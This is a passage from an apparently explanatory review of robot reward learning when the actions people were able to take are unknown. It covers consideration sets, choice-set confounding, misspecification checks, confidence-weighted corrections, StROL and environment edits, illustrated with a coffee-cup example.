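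One such assumption is that each person considers at least a minimum number of options. Bhattacharya and Martin describe work by Barseghyan and colleagues that combines this assumption with restrictions on preferences. A minimum of two would rule out the set that contains only the observed action. In the coffee example, though, a learner could still pair the 0.75 spill with whichever alternative fitted best, so the restrictions on preferences are needed as well. Another approach by the same group assumes that a single number describes how people's preferences differ, and uses characteristics that vary between buyers to separate preferences from attention.

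Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use the way buyers respond to changes in price or quality. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who buy two products at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$. In standard models where everyone considers everything and income does not affect the choice,

$$\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial p_2} = \frac{\partial q_2}{\partial p_1}$$

A small increase in the price of either product sends the same number of buyers to the other, but this can fail when prices affect attention. For example, people may look at rival brands only after their usual brand becomes more expensive, so they respond to a price rise at their usual brand but miss an equal price cut at a rival. The difference between these responses contains information about how many people were paying attention.

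Bhattacharya and Martin show that income can produce the same pattern. In their example, everyone considers all three alternatives, but money left over after buying the first is worth 1 + λ times as much as money left over after buying the others. The two responses are then $q_1q_2$ and $(1+\lambda)q_1q_2$, which differ whenever λ is above zero. Responses can also be equal without full attention, if each person considers a fixed but limited set of alternatives and income has no effect. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher already knows enough about preferences to rule out the other explanation.

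Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021) survey ways to estimate preferences when people have different choice sets that the researcher cannot see. They also warn that knowing people's preferences is not enough to predict what they will do, because that also depends on their choice sets. For instance, a robot could know that someone wants to keep a cup level and still wrongly predict whether they will spill it.

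Accurate prediction does not show that a model has separated limits from preferences. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) describes buyers using only a distribution over consideration sets, and finds that the sets alone can account for much of the predictive success of models that include both sets and preferences.

Strong incentives offer a cleaner test. If a subsidy is so large that nearly everyone who considers a product prefers it to all others, those who still don't buy it must have left it out of their consideration sets. Bhattacharya and Martin use this reasoning to show where their equivalence result stops holding. The corresponding test for the coffee user is to make keeping the cup level matter more to them than any effort it could plausibly take. If they still spill, reluctance to make that effort is no longer a good explanation. However, a large reward may make people pay more attention,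 in which case the test shows what they *can* consider rather than what they considered before.

People may also compare the options in an experiment with others that the researcher did not list. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* examines surveys in which respondents can refuse all the hypothetical options. They may refuse because they know of a real alternative, and leaving it out of the model can noticeably bias the results. The paper's model requires data on which real alternatives each respondent has, but not on which one they like best. Similarly, someone who ignores a robot's request for a correction may be planning to do the task themselves.

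### When people's options depend on their preferences

The joint inference above assumed that what people want and what they can do are independent. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study what happens when the two are related. Online shops, for example, show people products that match their tastes, so the options give information about a person's tastes before they choose anything.

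In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a cat over a dog three times in four. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog over a cat three times in four. Nobody picks a fish. Cat people have only a cat and a dog to choose from three quarters of the time, and the rest of the time they can also choose a fish. Dog people have the fish as an option three quarters of the time.

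Across the whole population, 62.5% would choose a dog, with or without the fish. But in the data, 50% chose a dog when there was no fish and 70% when there was one. The difference arises because the people who saw the fish were mostly dog people. An analyst who does not know which people are dog people might conclude that the fish makes dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the observed averages are reliable if either the options do not depend on the person or everyone has the same preferences. If neither condition holds, the averages can be wrong.

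One study of hotel booking data found evidence that many users saw hotels that already suited them and then picked the cheapest, which made price look more important than it was.

One remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of the probability that this kind of person would have seen those options. Among people who saw only the cat and dog, half are cat people and half are dog people. Cat people had a 3/4 chance of seeing this pair and dog people had a 1/4 chance, so each cat person gets a weight of 4/3 and each dog person a weight of 4. The weighted group is one quarter cat people, as in the population, and 62.5% of it chooses a dog. Another remedy is to include information about each person in the model of their preferences. Both remedies require data on what connects people to the options they see. Without such data, Tomlinson and colleagues group people by the options they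 saw and fit a separate model to each group.

The coffee example shows how much the connection can matter. Suppose half of all users have a joystick that cannot keep a cup level. If which joystick they have is unrelated to what they want, a spill of 0.75 gives the 65% belief in "upright" calculated earlier. But people who care about a level cup may have bought a better joystick. If only 10% of them have the limited joystick, compared with 90% of those who want to spill, the same demonstration gives a belief of 30%. The overall share of limited users is still one half, so a designer who knew only that share would get the wrong answer.

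With assistive robots, the connection between limits and preferences may be the opposite. A person who can't move a cup smoothly because of a tremor may, for that reason, care more than other people that the robot does. If 90% of people who want a level cup are limited, and 10% of other people are, the probability of "upright" is 77%.

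## Detecting a wrong assumption and limiting the damage

A robot that cannot find out what a person was able to do will sometimes assume the wrong set of options. Its designer can still help it detect the error or reduce the resulting harm.

### The impossible choice

In the simplest check, which Freedman and colleagues recommend, the robot falls back on a safe default when a person does something outside the assumed set. The coffee arm, for example, might put the cup down and wait.

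Suppose the learner assumes that the coffee user can spill 0, 0.25 or 0.5 of the cup. If the user spills 0.75, which is outside this set, the alarm goes off at the first attempt. This check doesn't require an estimate of the reward or of β. It detects when the assumed set leaves out something the person does, but it requires a fallback that is safe wherever the alarm might go off, and the robot isn't useful while the fallback is running.

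A wrong assumption can take a long time to detect if the person rarely picks the options missing from the model. For example, someone with β = 5 who wants the cup upright and could spill any of the five shares will spill more than half of the contents about once in 46 attempts.

This check never detects the error if the assumed set contains everything the person can do and more. If a user can spill only 0.75 or 1 and the learner assumes all five options, the user's choice will always be among those options, however often they repeat the task. Designers who assume that people could have demonstrated any trajectory therefore get no warning, although this is the error that makes the robot empty the cup.

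A designer can also disable the check by accident. The choice formula needs the observed action in its denominator, so a designer may naturally add each demonstration to the assumed set, as Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm does. After that, nothing the person does can fall outside the set. If the designer adds 0.75 to the set of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the belief in "upright" becomes 2.3%, the lowest figure in the earlier table of error classes. The robot had good evidence that its model was wrong, but adding the action made it confident in the wrong reward instead. The robot should therefore run the check before adding the action.

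When movements are continuous, the check also needs a tolerance, because a demonstration almost never matches a sampled trajectory exactly. The check will flag almost every demonstration if the tolerance is too tight, and hardly any if it is too loose.

A more flexible alarm would flag choices that are improbable under every candidate reward. It would still miss the coffee user, because when the learner assumes all five options were available, the user's choice, with a spill of 0.75, has a probability of 20% under the "spill" reward, the same as if the user had picked at random.

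### Learning less from corrections that do not fit

A robot can adjust how much it learns from each correction instead of stopping. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method for robots that lack a feature the person cares about. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body, which also brings it closer to the table. Because the robot has no feature for distance from people, a standard learner infers that the person wants the arm near the table.

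The method relies on the idea that people do not waste effort. If someone wanted the arm lower, they would push it straight down. The robot therefore looks for the gentlest push, $u_H^*$, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, $u_H$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. A push that wastes little effort gives a high $\hat\beta$, while a mostly sideways push that happens to lower the arm gives a low $\hat\beta$, which suggests that the person was correcting something else.

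The robot then scales its usual update. Written for rewards, where the paper uses costs, the rule is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, w\, \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

This is the update Losey and colleagues used, multiplied by *w*, the estimated probability that the push concerned a known feature. The robot learns as usual when *w* = 1 and ignores the push when *w* = 0. The value of *w* depends on $\hat\beta$ and on how the push changed the features. To calculate it, the researchers need examples of pushes they know are relevant or irrelevant.

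They collected these examples from 12 people, who each corrected a moving arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup it held. The arm did not learn during these trials. The researchers then calculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had known only some of the features. $\hat\beta$ was close to zero for irrelevant pushes, and significantly higher on average for relevant pushes, where it varied widely. The irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not mean to teach it.

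Twelve people then corrected a robot arm that learned from their pushes as it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. The researchers measured regret as the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path. Confidence weighting gave significantly lower regret than the standard update when the feature was missing (*p* = 0.001), but the two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with confidence weighting. They did not rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task, which is reasonable because ignoring a push cannot teach a robot a feature it lacks.

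#### Confidence in demonstrations

The same idea works for demonstrations. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot keeps a joint belief about θ and β. The method fixes the length of the weight vector, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, and β could not be interpreted on its own.

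Their robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It identified the right weights with a high β from a computer-generated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table. A real person's demonstration of the same preference also led to the right weights, but with a lower β. A third demonstration, also computer-generated, kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

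The assumed set in this test was 1,500 trajectories that an optimiser computed for random weights. A person guiding a heavy arm by hand may be unable to move it as smoothly as these trajectories. The lower β for the real demonstration could therefore reflect physical limits as well as carelessness, and the method does not measure the two separately.

#### Limited people and missing features

The push along the diagonal shows why the method cannot tell a limited person from a missing feature. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height. It sees a push of length 1 up the diagonal, which raises the cup by 0.71. A vertical push of length 0.71 would have done the same, so with *k* = 2,

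$$\hat\beta = \frac{2}{2(1 - 0.5)} = 2$$

Two different people could have made this push:

| Person | What they wanted | $\hat\beta$ | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can push in any direction | The cup further from their face, with no interest in its height | 2 | Ignore the push |
| Can push only along the diagonal | The cup higher | 2 | Learn about height |

The robot has to treat them alike because it searches for the gentlest push in an assumed set that contains every possible push. If the designer restricted that set to diagonal pushes, the robot would find that the second person had wasted no effort and would learn from their correction. Confidence weighting therefore requires knowing the feasible set to distinguish a limit on the person's pushes from a missing feature.

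Suppose the robot also has a feature for distance from the laptop. No gentler push would have changed both features in the same way, so a joint estimate of $\hat\beta$ is infinite, and the robot confidently learns equal weights. In practice, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. Each estimate is then 2, so the robot makes a smaller update that still treats the two features as equally important.

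The outcome is similar in the coffee example, where uncertainty about β slows the mistake but does not prevent it. Suppose the learner assumes all five options and initially considers β = 0, 1 and 5 equally likely. After one spill of 0.75, its belief in "upright" is 36%, compared with 7.6% when β was fixed at 5. After ten identical spills, that belief is 11%. If the candidate rewards include one for spilling about 70%, that reward explains the spill well at β = 5, so the spill gives the robot no evidence that its model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for missing features, noting that the more rewards a robot can represent, the more easily one of them will fit behaviour that has another cause. They expect that revealing the error would take much more input from the person.

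Confidence weighting is most useful when no known reward explains what the person did. It needs labelled examples, takes extra computation for each feature, and discards some useful corrections. For assistive robots, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ignore corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. The robot might then ignore most of what someone with a tremor or a weak arm does.

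### Learning that can report failure

Jin and colleagues proposed learning from the direction of a correction, which avoids some of these difficulties because the learner assumes only that the push was an improvement. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to safety constraints. The robot already has a cost function for its task and has to learn a limit on its behaviour, written as a weighted sum of features that must stay below zero. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

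After each correction, the robot discards candidate weights under which the push would have made its plan worse, taking both the task and the safety margin into account. It also discards weights under which the plan was already unsafe, because the researchers assume that people step in before the robot crosses the limit.

The robot always takes its next guess from the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With *r* unknown weights, this guarantees that every correction removes at least 1/*r* of the region's volume. The number of corrections the robot needs is then at most

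$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\, \rho^r / V_0\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

$V_0$ is the volume of the starting box, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that the person would accept, and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions. If the corrections meet the assumptions, no cut can remove any part of the ball of radius ρ. The region therefore cannot shrink below that ball's volume, so the robot must reach an acceptable guess before it runs out of corrections.

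The bound grows quickly with the number of features. For a box with sides of length 8 and ρ = 0.1, it is 11 corrections for two weights and about 400 for ten. The designer also has to guess ρ, since nobody knows in advance how much error a person will accept.

Xie and colleagues prove that if the starting box contains no acceptable weights, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box. If the robot's guess is very close to an edge after the maximum number of corrections, the robot concludes that its hypotheses probably do not include what the person wants. In a pendulum simulation, the box allowed weights only up to 0.8, but one of the true weights was 1. The guesses drifted towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

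This test covered a box that was too small, but not a missing feature. An acceptable weight near the edge could also set off a false alarm. The declaration also does not identify the cause, because a bad correction can remove the true weights from a box that originally contained them.

#### Results with people

Fifteen people taught the robot in two simulated games and one task with a real arm:

| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
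|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a drone through a gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Guide a robot arm through a narrow slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water into a sink while a real arm is moving | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A trial in the games failed if the person gave up or needed more than 25 corrections. The pouring task allowed 15 corrections and succeeded if more than 50 grams of water went into the sink. These results show that people can use the method, but the studies with people did not compare it with any other method.

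Xie and colleagues attribute most failures to wrong corrections. In one drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not repair the motion. Averaging several corrections before each cut reduces this risk. They suggest that future versions relax the cuts or filter out suspicious corrections.

Like Jin and colleagues' method, this one handles the diagonal push well, but is less suitable for someone who reacts slowly. If they push after the robot has crossed the limit, the second cut treats the unsafe plan as safe and removes the true weights. The researchers assume that the person's feasible set included stepping in earlier.

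What the robot learns also depends on where people need to correct it. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so most corrections came near the top edge, and the robot learned only that edge. It would probably fail with a target below the gate, even though it succeeded in training.

### Rules that tolerate imperfect corrections

Another approach is to change the update rule so that a wider range of pushes leads to the right weights. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, look for the pushes that bring the robot's estimate closer to the truth. Let *e* be the difference between the true weights and the current estimate, and let *g* be the direction of the update. An update of size α reduces the error if

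$$\alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(e \cdot g) < 0$$

The update has to point roughly towards the true weights and must not overshoot them by too much.

We can test this on the person who wants the cup higher but can push only along the diagonal. The true weights are (1, 0), and the estimate starts at (0, 0). The first diagonal push moves the estimate closer to the truth if α is below 1.41. Once the estimate reaches (0.5, 0.5), every further diagonal push moves it away from the truth, whatever the value of α, so a person who keeps pushing would undo some of what they had taught.

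StROL adds a learned term to the original rule. Before the robot interacts with anyone, a neural network trains on simulated people whose pushes differ from the ideal ones, and learns adjustments that satisfy the inequality as often as possible. The designer supplies a prior over what people want and a model of how they push. In the experiments, the learned term could be no larger than the original update, so that it could not completely override the person's correction.

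The prior can make up for missing knowledge about the person's options. If the designer knows that people want the cup either higher or lower and never care about the laptop, the trained rule can interpret a diagonal push as a request for height. But someone who does care about the laptop will then find it harder to teach the robot. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong a learned term can prevent people from teaching preferences the designer didn't expect.

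The tests of StROL used 250 simulated drivers on a motorway and 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm. The training data contained random errors but no consistent bias. When the simulated people behaved as expected, StROL learned significantly better than the existing methods. With more noise and added bias, it was still better for the arm but about equal to several of the others on the motorway. With a wrong prior, it lost its advantage in both settings.

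Twelve people then taught a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup around a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting it with StROL than with the one-feature rule or confidence weighting. Regret, measured against the best path under the true weights, was also lower. With the two older methods, some people gave up after a few corrections. The third task was outside the prior used in training, but the main results average over all three tasks, so they do not show how much of the benefit remained on that task.

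StROL addresses errors that the designer can simulate in advance. Its training used ideal pushes with random noise added. A joint limit differs from random noise because it rules out pushes in particular directions, and those directions change as the arm moves. A designer could include such limits in the simulated people, but would first have to know what they were.

### Asking the person

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask for clarification when every known reward has a low β. They leave open how it should choose its questions and explain what it has learned so far.

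Asking a person about their options can be more useful than asking about their goals. After one spill, the coffee learner that was unsure whether the user had all five options or only 0.75 and 1 assigned 65% probability to "upright". If the user then says they could not have kept the cup level, that probability rises to 77.7% if the learner treats the answer as certain, or to 74% if it assumes such answers are right 80% of the time. If the user says they could have kept the cup level, and the learner treats that answer as certain, the probability falls to 7.6%.

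But people do not always know what they could have done. The shopper who bought the flashy peanuts can say whether they noticed the cheaper pack, but a new joystick user may not know whether they could have kept the cup level. Asking also changes the options, because a shopper who has been asked about the cheaper pack will notice it on the next visit. The robot should interpret the second purchase differently from the first.

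The robot can avoid guessing what the user can do by supplying two options itself and asking which the user prefers. Suppose it shows one trajectory that delivers a full cup and one that spills 0.75, and the user prefers the full cup. At β = 5, this choice multiplies the odds of "upright" by exp(3.75), or about 43. Even if the learner had wrongly assumed that all five options were open, and so gave "upright" a probability of 7.6%, this one answer would raise it to 77.7%. The robot must be able to show both trajectories, however, and repeated demonstrations could still outweigh the answer if the learner keeps its wrong set of options.

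The calibration tasks from the previous section, such as emptying a cup and then carrying it level, work even if the person cannot describe their limits. But they require effort from people who may tire easily, and the results may no longer hold when the person's condition or the interface changes.

### Giving the person more ways to act

Some preferences leave no trace in behaviour, even if the learner knows exactly what the person could do. Suppose a feature has the same value *v* in every option the person has, and let $\theta_j$ be its weight. If *S*(*c*) is the reward that option *c* gets from all the other features, then

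$$P(c \mid \theta, C_H) = \frac{e^{\beta\theta_j v}\, e^{\beta S(c)}}{e^{\beta\theta_j v}\sum_{c' \in C_H} e^{\beta S(c')}} = \frac{e^{\beta S(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C_H} e^{\beta S(c')}}$$

The weight $\theta_j$ cancels, as the goal's value did when both paths near the rug led to the goal, so no amount of feedback from these options can reveal $\theta_j$. Unless the learner's prior links $\theta_j$ to other weights, its belief about $\theta_j$ stays the same.

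Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone who wants a cup kept away from a laptop. If both objects are on a table, moving an empty robot arm does not change the distance between them. A learner that wrongly assumes the person could have moved the cup might conclude that the person is happy with where the cup is.

This October 2026 paper addresses the problem by letting people change the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects around it in extended reality, which includes a virtual robot and virtual objects. The robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, so they cannot explain the edit, and the learner only has to infer why the person moved that object.

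The method, FERRET, learns new features from *traces*, sequences that start in a situation where a feature is strong and end in one where it is weak. For a robot that should not pass over a laptop, a trace can start with the arm above the laptop and end with the arm away from it. With environment edits, the laptop can move away from the arm instead.

In the most useful test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. Traces that moved the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup. From these traces, none of the models learned that the laptop was the object to avoid, and all of them gave high values to the area where the two objects had originally stood. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the *relational* model learned a feature close to the true one. This model receives hand-built descriptions of where the robot's hand is relative to each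 object. Two models that had to work out these relations from the geometry marked too large an area to avoid. FERL, the earlier method on which FERRET builds, could not connect the feature with the laptop.

More informative feedback therefore helped only when the model could represent it. The relational model was not best in every test. In a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, the two geometric models came close to zero error for the closed cup, which suggests that they may be better at learning when a preference applies. That test used only robot traces, so it gives no evidence about environment edits.

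Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and ran each condition with five random seeds. They have not yet done a user study. The results show that a scene edit can contain information that a robot correction lacks, but not that ordinary users would make the right edits.

Environment edits would also help the person who can push only along the diagonal. If they can move the laptop while the robot repeats its path, they can change the laptop's distance from the cup without changing the cup's height. This enlarges the feasible set, whereas the other remedies change only how the learner responds. Environment edits require an additional interface, a virtual copy of the scene and more work from the user.

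It also adds something the learner can get wrong. As with the off switch, doing nothing is evidence of approval only if the user knew they could move the laptop and was able to. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. A learner would need to know this before it could treat an untouched object as evidence.
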